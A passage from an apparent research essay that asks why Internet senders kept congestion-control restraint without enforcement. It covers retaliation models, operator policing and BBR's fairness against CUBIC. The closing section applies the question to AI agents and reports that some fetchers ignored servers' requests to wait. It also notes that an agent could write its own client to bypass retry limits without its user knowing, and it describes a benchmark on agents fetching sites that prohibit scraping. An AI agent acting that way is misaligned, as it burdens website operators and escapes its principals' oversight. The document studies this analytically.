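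If downloads compete with other traffic only occasionally, the average benefit of cheating is small, which makes the switching-cost argument more plausible. Suppose one download in twenty faces competition, and a more aggressive algorithm nearly doubles the speed of those downloads. The average speed across all downloads then rises by only about 5 per cent. A home user would hardly notice, but a large company might think the gain worthwhile, as Google did with the modest gain from a larger initial window.

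A bigger problem for this explanation is that the convention predates fast home connections. Senders adopted congestion control in the late 1980s, when several transfers could easily overwhelm a shared link, and kept it through years when a single upload could fill a home connection. Akella and colleagues wrote in 2002 that most flows carried only a few packets, but the long transfers of that period faced much more competition than they would on a fast home connection today. The lack of competing traffic can help explain why restraint continues now, but it explains much less about how restraint survived its first two decades.

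If flows seldom compete, aggressive algorithms also do little harm. Brown and colleagues argue that, if their hypothesis is true, designers should worry less about fairness between flows and more about handling links whose capacity varies. They think companies have already responded to the growing separation of traffic by developing more aggressive algorithms. BBR's gains against CUBIC suggest that such algorithms can still take a lot of bandwidth when flows do compete.

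## Fear of retaliation and controls by network operators

A firm that could gain from a more aggressive algorithm may still avoid using one if it expects rival senders to become aggressive in turn or network operators to limit its traffic. If either threat is real, the restraint was less voluntary than it looks.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Avramopoulos's view that large firms fear retaliation goes back to an earlier model in *Architectural innovation* (Avramopoulos, 2012). The model was meant to answer Papadimitriou's question about which game has TCP congestion control as its equilibrium. In it, n senders share one link and play the same game repeatedly. In each round, a sender either keeps TCP's congestion control or drops congestion control altogether. Dropping it always benefits a sender more in the current round, but all senders are worse off if they all do it.

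The paper's example has two senders and a link with 100 units of bandwidth. Each cell gives A's share first and then B's.

| | B keeps congestion control | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps congestion control | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| A drops it | 90, 10 | 15, 15 |

Avramopoulos writes that, in the mixed case, the sender that keeps congestion control gets the 90 units. This must be a mistake, because it contradicts the assumption that a sender gains more by dropping congestion control.

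If the senders play only once, both drop congestion control and get 15. If they play repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on what the others did. Avramopoulos considers the rule of starting with restraint and continuing only while all the other senders showed restraint in the previous round. Write fₙ₋₁ for a sender's payoff when everyone is restrained, gₙ₋₁ for its payoff when it alone defects, and g₀ for its payoff when everyone defects. The discount factor α is the value today of one unit received a round later. Permanent restraint is worth fₙ₋₁/(1 − α). Defecting brings gₙ₋₁ once and g₀ in every later round, which is worth gₙ₋₁ + αg₀/(1 − α). Restraint is the better choice if

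α ≥ (gₙ₋₁ − fₙ₋₁) / (gₙ₋₁ − g₀)

In the example, this is (90 − 50)/(90 − 15) = 40/75, or about 0.53, so a sender holds back if it values the next round at least 53 per cent as much as the current one.

That condition is easy to meet. A round is the time rivals need to notice a defection and respond. A firm that discounts future income by 10 per cent a year would hold back even if retaliation took six and a half years, as long as it was certain to come.

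The threshold of 0.53 does not quite fit the example, however. With only two senders, the rule amounts to tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. A sender facing tit-for-tat can defect every second round and collect 90, 10, 90, 10. The average is still 50, but the 90 comes first, so this beats a steady 50 at any discount factor below 1. The threshold therefore holds only if the punishment lasts. With three or more senders it does, because after a single defection all the others defect in the next round, each then sees the rest defecting, and nobody returns to restraint.

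### Whether senders would retaliate

To follow this rule, a sender must know what all the others did, and large firms seldom know this. Companies increasingly write their own congestion control algorithms, and Mishra and colleagues built Nebby to identify them because existing tools did so poorly.

Permanent punishment also leaves no room for mistakes. In 2000, Floyd noted that some TCP implementations might fail to avoid congestion properly just because they were badly written. If each of 100 senders has a 1 per cent chance per year of making a mistake that looks like defection, there is a 63 per cent chance that restraint ends for everyone within a year.

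Voluntary restraint survived several visible breaches. Google and Microsoft exceeded the limit on the initial window, browsers went from two connections to six, and the first version of BBR took far more than an equal share of bandwidth when competing with CUBIC. The file-sharing service Mega opens several connections to transfer one file, and in tests from 2024 it left some competing services with less than a fifth of their fair share. Philip and colleagues, who describe those tests, report that Mega had not fixed the problem. None of these cases led other senders to abandon congestion control, so those senders cannot have been following Avramopoulos's rule as written. They may have followed a more forgiving rule, though it would have been a weaker deterrent.

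Philip and colleagues think that large firms value a "detente", in which each treats its competitors' traffic well so that they will do the same. However, they have seen no public dispute between service providers over congestion control, and there seems to be no documented case of retaliation. If nobody had ever defected, the lack of retaliation would prove little, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. But Mega gave its competitors a reason to retaliate, and they apparently did nothing.

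The threat is also much weaker against modest deviations. Suppose two senders share the link equally and one doubles its aggressiveness, which raises its share from 50 units to about 67. If the other follows, their shares are equal again, but each might get only 49 because slightly more capacity is lost to resending. The threshold is now (66.7 − 50)/(66.7 − 49), or 0.94. The firm that discounts by 10 per cent a year would hold back only if its rival responded within about seven months. Fear of retaliation can therefore better explain why senders avoid overload than why they remain TCP-friendly.

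Avramopoulos favours conditional restraint partly because tit-for-tat is the simplest strategy that sustains cooperation. But a sender that never reconsiders its default doesn't need a strategy. The players in the model are individual transfers, which end long before a sender could use them to punish anyone. To address this, Avramopoulos attributes the reasoning to content providers, but universities and research laboratories sent much of the traffic when restraint began.

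### BBR as a test of the threat

Several large content firms adopted BBR after Google did. If this was the retaliation Avramopoulos predicted, it was poorly targeted, because a firm that switches to BBR takes bandwidth from whoever shares its bottlenecks, and senders still using CUBIC have more to lose than Google.

Rivals are more likely to imitate than to retaliate. Google introduced BBR in 2016 to deal with long queues and the weaknesses of loss-based algorithms, according to *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Other content firms had the same problems and could get the code from Linux. Avramopoulos expects rivals to "follow suit" to avoid giving a competitor an advantage, so his argument doesn't strictly require them to punish anyone. But by that argument, the prospect of imitation should have deterred Google,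 which instead released BBR's code for anyone to copy.

Netflix, which competes with YouTube for viewers, did not even copy Google's BBR. It was still using Reno in 2023, and its next step was to send video more slowly. Google later made BBR gentler, but Ware and colleagues attribute the revisions to unfairness that researchers kept finding and to technical faults such as excessive retransmissions. The IETF also requires BBR's third version to coexist better with CUBIC before it can become a standard. Criticism from engineers seems to have influenced Google more than anything its rivals did.

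### Limits that operators already impose

A network operator can limit a customer's traffic without knowing which algorithm produced it. Brown and colleagues argue that operators have good commercial reasons to do so, citing Paul and colleagues (2023), who found that American providers each offered between 3 and 11 plans, at monthly prices from $20 to $120. If a provider let customers on its cheapest plan exceed that plan's speed, it would sell few of its other plans.

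An operator can enforce a plan's rate by policing or shaping traffic. With policing, the operator's equipment adds tokens to a notional bucket at the plan's rate, and each packet that passes uses some up. When the bucket is empty, the equipment drops packets. Saved tokens allow a short burst at the start of a transfer, often followed by heavy losses when they run out. Shaping instead queues excess packets and releases them at the permitted rate.

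Flach, Terzis and colleagues (2016), in *An Internet-Wide Analysis of Traffic Policing*, found policing in up to 7 per cent of transfers with heavy packet loss. Brown and colleagues misreport this as 7 per cent of measured paths. The 2016 study examined a week of traffic from Google's servers in September 2015, about 270 billion packets sent to customers of 28,400 networks. Slides that Flach, Papageorge and colleagues (2017) prepared for network operators show that policing was rare among all transfers.

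| Region | Policed, of all transfers | Policed, of transfers that lost 15 or more packets | Loss rate when policed | Loss rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1.3% | 6.6% | 24.9% | 2.9% |
| Africa | 1.3% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 4.1% |
| Europe | 0.7% | 5.0% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
| South America | 0.7% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 2.3% |
| Australia | 0.4% | 2.0% | 21.0% | 1.8% |
| North America | 0.2% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 1.0% |

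These figures leave out shaping, which is harder to detect from outside, so rate limits as a whole must be more common. Policing is also routine for business customers. Tinka (2023), in *Re: Lossy cogent p2p experiences?*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, called it "pretty standard" at the edge of a network, where customer traffic enters.

Each provider that Flach and colleagues examined closely enforced only a handful of rates, most of which matched advertised plans. A policer of this kind limits customers to the speed they have paid for, dropping packets above that rate even if the link has room for them. It treats a standard flow no better than an aggressive one. If two downloads share a plan of 20 megabits per second, the policer limits their total to 20 but does not affect how they divide it.

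Google adapted BBR to rate limits imposed by network operators. If two consecutive measurement intervals show losses of at least 20 per cent and nearly the same throughput, the algorithm treats the path as policed and stays at or below the estimated rate for 48 round trips. Operators can therefore influence even a sender that mostly disregards loss, but here they enforce only a speed limit.

Some operators also throttle, or deliberately slow down, particular applications. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a phone app that about 126,000 people used between January 2018 and January 2019. The app replayed recorded traffic from services such as YouTube and Netflix, then sent the same traffic with every bit inverted so that the operator's equipment could not recognise the service. If only the recognisable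 version was slow, the operator was probably throttling that service.

Li and colleagues had enough tests to judge 144 providers and found throttling at 30 of them, in seven countries. Typical limits were 1.5 or 4 megabits per second. Some providers disclosed the practice poorly, and one falsely denied it, so this is a clear case of hidden control. But the operators chose which traffic to throttle by application. The method compared two versions of the same traffic, so it would miss a penalty for ignoring congestion, which would affect both equally.

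### Isolation and spare capacity

Operators can also keep one customer's traffic from crowding out another's by serving customers in turn instead of in order of arrival. Mobile and satellite networks commonly do something like this. When Floyd and Fall simulated a router that served individual flows in turn, a flow without congestion control got only about a quarter of a link it shared with three TCP flows, however fast it sent.

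Senders still need congestion control when routers isolate flows, because dividing a link fairly doesn't stop senders from filling their shares with packets that never arrive. Floyd and Fall also ran the earlier collapse scenario with three uncontrolled flows and one TCP flow, so that packets used capacity on a shared link and were then dropped at a narrower second link. Useful traffic on the shared link fell to 10 per cent of capacity when the router served packets in order of arrival, and to 35 per cent when it took turns between flows.

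Most operators that isolate traffic separate customers from one another, but not the flows of a single customer. It is also unclear how common isolation is on fixed networks. Brown and colleagues consider it widespread, whereas Philip and colleagues write that most providers do little to police congestion between users and forward packets in order of arrival. Justine Sherry of Carnegie Mellon University belongs to both groups.

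A cap on each customer's speed does not stop one customer from taking more than an equal share of a link if the operator has sold more speed than the link can carry. Suppose 100 customers with plans of 100 megabits per second share a link of 1,000. If 20 of them download at once, each gets 50. If one of the 20 uses an algorithm twice as aggressive as the others use, that customer gets about 95, which is still within the plan, so a policer would never act.

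Spare capacity makes congestion less likely. Brown and colleagues cite Cardona Restrepo and Stanojevic (2012) on the practice of upgrading links between networks to keep their use below 60 to 70 per cent. They also cite Feldmann and colleagues (2020), who found that networks at exchange points in Europe and the United States increased capacity by up to 20 per cent in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dhamdhere and colleagues (2018) found no widespread, lasting congestion on the links directly connecting access providers to transit and content networks. Extra capacity removes much of the reason to cheat, but it does not penalise those who do.

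The studies behind this account date from 2012 to 2023, so they provide little evidence of why restraint lasted through the 1990s. Even then, the speed of a customer's line limited their total traffic. A home user with a 56-kilobit-per-second modem could not have sent data faster than that with any algorithm.

### Penalties for individual flows

Engineers proposed harsher measures before TCP had its modern congestion control. In late 1983, a faulty computer on the ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, began resending the same packet as fast as the network would accept it, overwhelming the router that connected Ford Aerospace's network to the ARPANET. The router repeatedly sent Source Quench messages asking the computer to slow down, but the computer ignored them. Ford's network was effectively cut off for several hours, until the faulty machine crashed.

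*Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) suggested that failure to respond to Source Quench should be grounds for a router to disconnect the sender, though Nagle admitted that detecting such a failure was "non-trivial". He also proposed a milder defence, in which a full router would discard the newest packet from whichever sender had the most packets waiting, but he had not tried it. In practice, he and his colleagues had dealt with some badly behaved computers by contacting their administrators privately.

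Nagle's test relied on the Source Quench signal, which soon fell out of use. *Deprecation of ICMP Source Quench* (Gont, 2012) records that it was already rare by 1994 and that virtually all popular systems had stopped supporting it by 2005.

Floyd and Fall's 1999 proposal relied on packet loss instead. A router would look for fast flows during congestion and restrict those that failed a test. In one test, the router can treat a flow as unresponsive to congestion if the loss rate more than quadruples and the flow still sends at over 90 per cent of its earlier speed. Another test compares the flow's speed with that of a standard TCP flow. The router could then hold an offender to the same bandwidth as other flows or give it less. Giving it less would be a stronger deterrent, but it would do more harm if the router had made a mistake.

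A moderately aggressive sender could pass both tests. The flow described earlier, which cuts its window by only an eighth after a loss, halves its speed when the loss rate quadruples, so it counts as responsive. The other test requires the flow's round-trip time, which the router does not have. Floyd and Fall suggest using twice the delay of the router's own outgoing link as a minimum. If that gives 20 milliseconds and the loss rate is 1 per cent, the square-root formula allows 610 packets per second. With a true round-trip time of 60 milliseconds, the aggressive flow sends 457 packets per second, which is under the limit but more than twice the 203 of a standard flow on the same path.

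Operators never deployed these tests, but the possibility that they would might have deterred cheating. Felten replied, in Princeton CITP's summary, that a greedy user would cheat until providers fought back. This is a good objection to any countermeasure that only removes the gain, because someone who enjoys faster downloads for six months and then loses the advantage is still better off. The objection is weaker against disconnection, because the offender would also lose service.

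Felten's reply is less convincing when applied to companies. A firm that develops a "booster" needs time to recover its costs, and might not start if it expected operators to make the product useless. That could help explain why such products are missing, although no firm is known to have given this as its reason.

Cable networks now have a working version of what Floyd and Fall wanted, for one kind of traffic. *The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency* (Briscoe and White, 2026) describes a mechanism for a queue reserved for flows that keep delays short. When the delay in that queue is about to exceed a threshold, the algorithm identifies the flows most likely to be responsible and removes some or all of their packets from the queue. Comcast had installed separate low-latency queues in more than 7.5 million homes by July 2025 (Ledesma and Livingood, 2025, *Interplay Between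 CCAs and Speed Tests*). However, a provider can run such queues without this protection, and the mechanism does not assess flows in the ordinary queue.

"Without enforcement" is accurate only for the congestion response of individual flows. Operators often limit how much a customer can send or receive in total, and some slow down particular applications. On most paths, though, nobody checks whether a flow backs off when the link is full, or by how much.

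## What kind of restraint survived, and which explanation fits

Overload avoidance has survived better than TCP-friendliness. Almost every widely used algorithm is still designed to avoid overloading the network. TCP-friendliness had already weakened in several ways before Google released BBR in 2016, and BBR weakened it further. An explanation of why restraint persisted has to account for both facts.

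### The case that TCP-friendliness is over

In 2020 Brown and colleagues argued that senders had widely kept to TCP-friendliness for more than twenty years, but that the era of universal friendliness was "essentially over". Their main evidence was BBR, which Google deployed even though a single BBR flow took 35 to 40 per cent of a link against as many as 16 CUBIC flows, about ten times as much as each competitor. Brown and colleagues named Netflix as a second large user of BBR, although three years later Mishra and colleagues found Netflix running Reno.

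In *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024), Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues gave a longer list of firms that use BBR for much of their traffic: Google, Amazon, Akamai, Dropbox and Spotify. They were less concerned with BBR's unfairness than with how little resistance it met. In slides for an IETF talk on the paper, they observed that worries about friendliness "clearly did not prevent" the deployment of new algorithms.

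Brown and colleagues see a technical trade-off, rather than carelessness, as the cause. Their 2020 paper cites a proof that, in a simple model, a loss-based algorithm that is friendly to standard TCP cannot reach certain levels of efficiency or speed up quickly on an empty path. Algorithms that respond to delay have the opposite problem, because they back off while CUBIC keeps filling the buffer. Google's engineers wanted BBR to be able to compete with CUBIC. According to the paper, the engineers also intended BBR to be TCP-friendly, so the norm seems to have influenced their aims even though it did not stop the release.

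The claim of twenty years of compliance is overstated. Browsers had tripled their connections per server by about 2008, and CUBIC is friendly only on slower or shorter paths. The IETF's CUBIC specification compares it with Reno at a round-trip time of 0.1 seconds. If one packet in a thousand is lost, both average 38 packets in transit. At one loss in a million, CUBIC averages about 5,900 and Reno about 1,200. By Floyd and Fall's original definition, the Linux default had been unfriendly on fast, clean paths since 2004, when Linux adopted CUBIC's predecessor, BIC. Brown and colleagues concede in a footnote that even the strongest early advocates of friendliness thought it unworkable at high speeds. BBR therefore broke a compromise under which new algorithms could send faster than Reno where Reno was slow, but were supposed to match it elsewhere.

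Laboratory tests of published code can miss changes firms make on their own servers. Rüth, Kunze and Hohlfeld (2019), in *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness*, compared traffic from six large content providers with traffic from their own machines, under conditions like those of a home connection. Some of the providers' algorithms divided bandwidth very unevenly. The unfairness decreased when the router kept flows in separate queues and controlled the length of each queue.

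### How BBR came to take a fixed share

*Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) explains why the first version of BBR takes the same share of bandwidth however many CUBIC flows it competes with. BBR limits its packets in transit to twice the product of its estimated bandwidth and its estimated round-trip time. Google added this cap as a safety measure, but it determines BBR's speed when BBR competes for bandwidth.

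Suppose that a link has capacity c and a large buffer of size q, which is usually full, and that the CUBIC flows together hold a share p of both. BBR's bandwidth estimate is then (1 − p)c. About every ten seconds BBR nearly stops sending, so that its own packets drain from the queue and it can measure the round trip on an empty path. The CUBIC flows do not stop, however, and their packets still occupy pq of the buffer. BBR therefore measures a round trip of about pq/c, ignoring the much shorter delay of the path itself. Its cap becomes

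cap = 2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c = 2p(1 − p)q

BBR mostly ignores loss, so it pushes the CUBIC flows back until its own packets in the queue, (1 − p)q, reach the cap. Setting (1 − p)q equal to the cap gives p = 1/2. BBR therefore gets half the link, though its brief pauses reduce that share to around 40 per cent. The calculation does not include the number of CUBIC flows.

BBR does better with smaller buffers. The table applies the full formula to one BBR flow on a 10-megabit-per-second link with a 40-millisecond round trip, before subtracting the pauses. It gives buffer sizes as multiples of the data that the path holds when the queue is empty, which here is about 33 packets.

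| Buffer size | BBR's predicted share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 58% |
| 32 | 52% |

Whether 40 per cent is too much depends on how many other flows share the link. It is less than an equal share against one CUBIC flow, but nearly seven times an equal share against 16. Google's early presentations showed tests of the first kind. Google's engineers and their critics could therefore both run accurate tests and reach opposite conclusions.

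Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, found that BBR's and CUBIC's shares of bandwidth also swing over time. If CUBIC has many packets in the queue when BBR pauses, BBR overestimates the round-trip time, by 34 per cent in one of their tests, and sends aggressively for the next ten seconds. By the next pause CUBIC's share has shrunk, so BBR measures the round-trip time correctly and CUBIC recovers. In their experiments with ten flows, BBR's advantage was largest when BBR flows were in the minority, as they are for any firm that adopts BBR early.

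### The reply from BBR's designers

Google answered with two new versions of BBR. BBRv2, from 2019, responds to loss, and APNIC's *Bytes from IETF 120* (2024) describes a test in which it shared a link more or less equally with CUBIC. BBRv3 followed in July 2023. Cardwell (2023), in *Linux TCP BBRv3 open source release and IETF 117 talk video*, explained that the team changed the version number because it had fixed faults in how flows converge on their bandwidth, "so that many conclusions about BBRv2 will no longer apply". The *updated BBR Internet Draft* (2024) includes the loss rate among the measurements BBR uses to model the path.

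The most thorough independent comparison, *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025), supports much of this. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues ran all three versions of BBR on a public research network, with buffers from 1 to 64 times what the path holds. Their results for the first version matched the 2019 model to within about 7 percentage points on average. When competing with a single CUBIC flow, the third version took close to an equal share of the bandwidth if the buffer was small, and less than an equal share if it was large.

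In earlier tests that Weyulu took part in, the third version of BBR had dominated CUBIC in small buffers. Sarpkaya and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to round-trip times, which were 100 milliseconds in those tests and 30 or 40 in theirs. Small buffers cause frequent losses, and CUBIC takes longer to recover from each one on a long path, giving BBR time to take over. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) also found that the third version's friendliness depends on buffer size. In *2BRobust* (2026), the deciding factor was processor time. When both sending machines were short of it, CUBIC took 60 to 75 per cent of the link, even against a version of BBR patched to cope better.

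| Conditions | Third version's share against CUBIC |
|---|---|
| Small buffer, round trips of 30 to 40 ms | About equal |
| Small buffer, round trips of 100 ms | More than equal |
| Large buffer | Less than equal |
| Both senders short of processor time | 25–40%, with the patch |

Results on satellite links are also mixed. *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026) reports that BBR's third version does not consistently dominate downloads, and that when two of its flows compete, the outcome depends on which arrives first.

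The third version is clearly gentler than the first, but Brown and colleagues still classify it as unfriendly, and a sender that is friendly only under some conditions fails Floyd and Fall's test. Sarpkaya and colleagues ran the third version against CUBIC with one flow on each side and with five on each side, but they did not repeat the experiment that gave BBR its reputation, which ran one BBR flow against 16 CUBIC flows. The reply also covers only senders that have upgraded, and most sites that chose the first version in 2019 were still running it four years later.

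This suggests that the norm changed without disappearing. It no longer keeps a firm from deploying an algorithm before outsiders have checked it. But researchers objected to BBR, and Google spent years revising it. According to *BBR Congestion Control Draft* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2025), an IETF working group adopted the specification in October 2024, eight years after BBR's first release. Its editors are from Google and Meta, and the aim is to publish it as experimental. Firms that could ignore the IETF still want its approval, but they now seek it after deployment.

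### Overload avoidance survived

Brown and colleagues propose replacing friendliness with a weaker standard. They call an algorithm "reasonable" if it uses the available bandwidth effectively while avoiding persistent and significant loss. Every proposed algorithm they know of is compatible with this standard. Loss-based algorithms cause persistent but low loss, and BBR causes occasional heavy loss, for example when a link's capacity suddenly drops. They see only one realistic cause of loss that is both persistent and heavy, which is a deliberate attack that floods a target with traffic.

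Even the first version of BBR usually avoids overload, although it barely responds to loss. It sets its speed from the fastest delivery rate it has measured over the past ten round trips. If a link's capacity halves, the old measurements expire and BBR slows to the new rate. With round trips of 40 milliseconds, that takes about 0.4 seconds. During that time, it may lose up to half its packets if there is little room to queue them. A sender at a fixed rate would keep losing half its packets indefinitely.

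Nearly every known algorithm passes, but TCP Brutal fails outright, and several first-version BBR flows sharing a small buffer could cause sustained loss. Sarpkaya and colleagues confirmed high losses in small buffers for the first version, and found minimal losses for the third except when it competed with the first. BBR can still be wasteful on difficult links. In *Small Language Model-based Control for BBR over Low Earth Orbit Satellite Internet* (2026), BBR was much faster than CUBIC over Starlink but resent far more packets, mainly because of its probing for bandwidth. But no large sender is known to have adopted an algorithm that ignores overload, and Google removed the worst of this fault from BBR.

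### Whether the Internet needed restraint

Floyd feared that unrestrained senders would bring back congestion collapse, and Brown and colleagues still expect increasingly aggressive algorithms to damage the Internet if nothing replaces friendliness. In *Is the "Law of the Jungle" Sustainable for the Internet?* (2009), Bonald, Feuillet and Proutiere tested the assumption behind this fear by modelling a network with no congestion control.

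Bonald and colleagues modeled a network in which every source sends at its maximum rate, however many packets it loses, and measured efficiency as the highest load the network can sustain. Transfers start at random times. An ideal erasure code spreads each file's contents across many packets so that the receiver can rebuild the file from any large enough set of them, and no packet that arrives is a useless duplicate.

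They found that collapse generally did not occur. Efficiency stayed above 90 per cent for most network layouts, as long as each source's maximum rate was one or two orders of magnitude below the capacity of the links. If routers dropped packets so that flows got fair shares, efficiency was 100 per cent in every case.

The condition on source rates matters because many small senders rarely all send at once. Suppose that transfers arrive at random and bring a link 90 per cent of the traffic it can carry. Standard queueing theory gives the proportion of time for which the active sources together send more than the link can take:

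| Maximum rate of each source | Time the link is overloaded |
|---|---|
| Equal to the link's capacity | 81% |
| A tenth of it | 60% |
| A hundredth | 20% |
| A thousandth | Less than 0.1% |

With ideal coding, every packet that an overloaded link delivers is useful, so the link itself wastes no capacity. The network wastes capacity only when routers drop packets partway along their path, which seldom happens if overloads are rare or brief.

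Floyd's simulation of collapse does not meet these conditions, because her uncontrolled flow could send faster than the whole shared link. The early Internet did not meet them either. In Jacobson's 1988 test, machines on 10 megabit-per-second local networks shared a 0.23 megabit-per-second link, so each could have sent about 43 times as fast as the link could carry. The collapses of 1986 also involved senders resending packets unnecessarily, which the model excludes by assumption.

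Today the condition holds best in the middle of the network, where a link may carry thousands of flows that are each small relative to its capacity, but it fails on the link into a home. A server sending at 10 gigabits per second to a customer with a line of 100 megabits per second would lose 99 of every 100 packets, after all 100 had crossed the provider's network.

Such a network could still be unpleasant to use, even with high efficiency. If 120 sources each send at a hundredth of a link's capacity, the link stays full of useful data but drops one packet in six. Voice calls cannot tolerate that much loss, though a file transfer with good coding can.

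The fear of collapse was therefore justified for the network that Jacobson repaired, and it still applies near the edges. But it is a poor argument for strict friendliness, which mainly affects who gets the bandwidth. If a network can often do without any congestion control, it can surely tolerate senders that slow down somewhat less than Reno.

### How the explanations fare

The table compares what each explanation predicts in four situations. "Holds" and "weakens" refer to restraint beyond what is needed to avoid overload. The small-gains explanation has two rows because the effort of switching and the lack of rival flows lead to different predictions. The test case for full links shared by strangers is the Internet of the late 1980s and 1990s, when senders kept the convention even though long transfers often competed.

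| Explanation | Default is easy to change | Strangers share the full link | Sender is a large, skilled firm | Violations are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' defaults | Weakens. Met by download accelerators, failed on Linux servers | Holds. Met | Firm picks its own algorithm. Met: BBR | No effect. Failed: Google revised BBR |
| Norms and reputation | Holds among engineers. Met: Scalable TCP stayed rare | Holds. Met | Firm seeks approval first. Failed: BBR | Firm retreats or justifies itself. Met: BBR, opening window |
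| Harm to own connection | Holds for uploads. Untested: surveys cover servers | Weakens. Failed | Firm spares its own users. Met: LEDBAT in Windows | No effect. Untested: BBR's faults hurt Google too |
| Gain not worth the effort | Weakens. Met by accelerators, failed on servers | Holds while switching is hard. Met | Firm takes small gains. Met: opening window | Others copy easy gains. Met: opening window |
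| Few rival flows | Holds. Met: Scalable TCP stayed rare | Weakens. Failed | Firm worries little about fairness. Met: BBR | Few victims complain. Untested |
| Fear of retaliation | Holds if rivals can respond. Untested | Weakens if cheats are anonymous. Failed | Firm holds back. Failed: BBR | Rivals punish. Failed: Mega |
| Operator controls | Holds where operators check flows. Untested | Weakens without checks. Failed | Firm adapts to limits. Met: BBR and policing | Operators penalise the flow. Failed: Mega |

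Counting the predictions each explanation meets is a poor way to compare them, because BBR appears in several rows and some predictions are easy to meet. Almost any explanation would allow a large firm to write its own software, for instance. The failed predictions are more informative. Retaliation fits the evidence worst, because firms broke the convention in public and nobody is known to have punished them. Operator controls limit a customer's total speed, but they cannot explain why individual flows backed off when almost no router checked.

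Software defaults best explain restraint in the first two decades. They account for the behaviour of billions of machines whose owners never considered congestion control, and the explanation holds for both crowded and empty links. Defaults do not explain why vendors chose restraint. The most likely reason is the norms of a small engineering community, though it also helped that a vendor with most of the market had little to gain from cheating. Those norms made firms explain themselves and sometimes revise their software, but they did not prevent the deployment of BBR.

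A simpler explanation for overload avoidance is that flooding a full link harms the sender's own transfers and often its own users. A firm can discover this from its own measurements without caring about anyone else's traffic. This would explain why Google's engineers tolerated an unfair share for longer than they would have tolerated a useless one. A modest advantage over CUBIC does the sender almost no harm, so self-interest doesn't give it the same reason to stay friendly to other traffic.

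### Telling the remaining explanations apart

The main uncertainty today is whether ordinary servers keep using CUBIC out of habit and respect for the norm, or because a more aggressive algorithm would gain them nothing. Existing speed test records cannot settle this, but the Nimbus probe that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2023 could show how often there is a competing flow to take bandwidth from.

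Researchers would need to run this test on a random sample of paths, including slow connections and busy evenings. If they found no competing traffic in 1,000 tests, they could be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in less than about 0.3 per cent of cases. Its absence would then be enough to explain why hardly anyone cheats. If they found competing traffic in a tenth of the tests, many senders would be passing up a real gain by not cheating.

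As a second step, a speed-test service could measure that gain directly by assigning a more aggressive algorithm to a random half of its tests and comparing the speeds on paths where the probe had found competition. If the gain were large and popular sites still declined to take it, that would point to norms or inertia. Telling those two apart would require observing what administrators do when the default itself becomes more aggressive. They would keep the new default if inertia explained their restraint, but at least some would switch back if they were following a norm.

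## Suppliers, norms and reputation in AI agent populations

The defaults, norms and concern for reputation that helped restrain Internet senders may be weaker among AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions, such as calling services, for a user or firm. Many of these actions are requests to websites with limited capacity, so agents put a similar strain on a different shared resource. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, saw page requests prompted by users' questions to AI assistants grow more than fifteenfold during 2025.

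The operating system's congestion control still applies to an agent's packets, but nothing in the kernel limits how many pages the agent requests or how soon it retries after a busy server rejects a request.

### Who sets the defaults

The market for AI models is concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Spending only roughly indicates who sends the most requests. Even a supplier behind 40 per cent of the agents at a busy service would not be deterred by harm to its own customers, because doubling its agents' aggressiveness would make them 43 per cent faster under the vendor-share formula.

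An agent includes a model and a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government). Anthropic supplies the harness Claude Code and OpenAI supplies Codex, while OpenClaw is an open-source harness. A default for handling a busy server could be set in the model, the harness or a library that the harness uses.

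In 2025, the official Python libraries of OpenAI and Anthropic retried a failed request up to twice by default, after about half a second and then about a second. If the server sent a Retry-After header, which specifies how long a client should wait, the libraries used that wait if it was a minute or less. These delays are a weaker restraint than TCP's response to congestion, because they space out retries of one request without slowing new ones. If a program starts 50 requests a second and they all fail, two retries each raise the load to 150 requests a second.

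These libraries handle calls to the supplier's own models, so their restraint protects the supplier's servers. Different code fetches pages from other people's websites. Chen and colleagues tested that code between September and November 2026 by asking AI services about pages on two websites that the researchers ran. They made the server fail in various ways and counted the requests each question produced.

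| Server's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error (500) | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Permanent error (403 or 404) | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirects (number followed) | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

None of the services acted on Retry-After. This matters little for Anthropic's fetcher, which gave up after one failure and so sent fewer requests than a client that waits and tries again. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, many at the same time, whether or not the server was failing. All three companies answered later questions from stored copies of pages, which reduces the website's load and saves the company money.

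OpenAI and Anthropic thus wrote client libraries that obey requests to wait from the companies' own servers, but their fetchers ignore the same requests from other servers. Operating system vendors had less room to make this distinction because one congestion control algorithm handled all of a machine's TCP traffic.

### Why an agent's default binds less

Unlike a kernel, an agent may look for alternatives to its defaults, because it normally works by trying one thing, observing the result and trying another. If a library stops after two retries, an agent that can write code can write its own client without that limit, and its user may never find out.

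Operators can also change how an agent behaves by giving it a single sentence of instruction. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked agents built on six models to fetch the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit automated collection. They varied the wording of the request and recorded how often each agent refrained from fetching the page.

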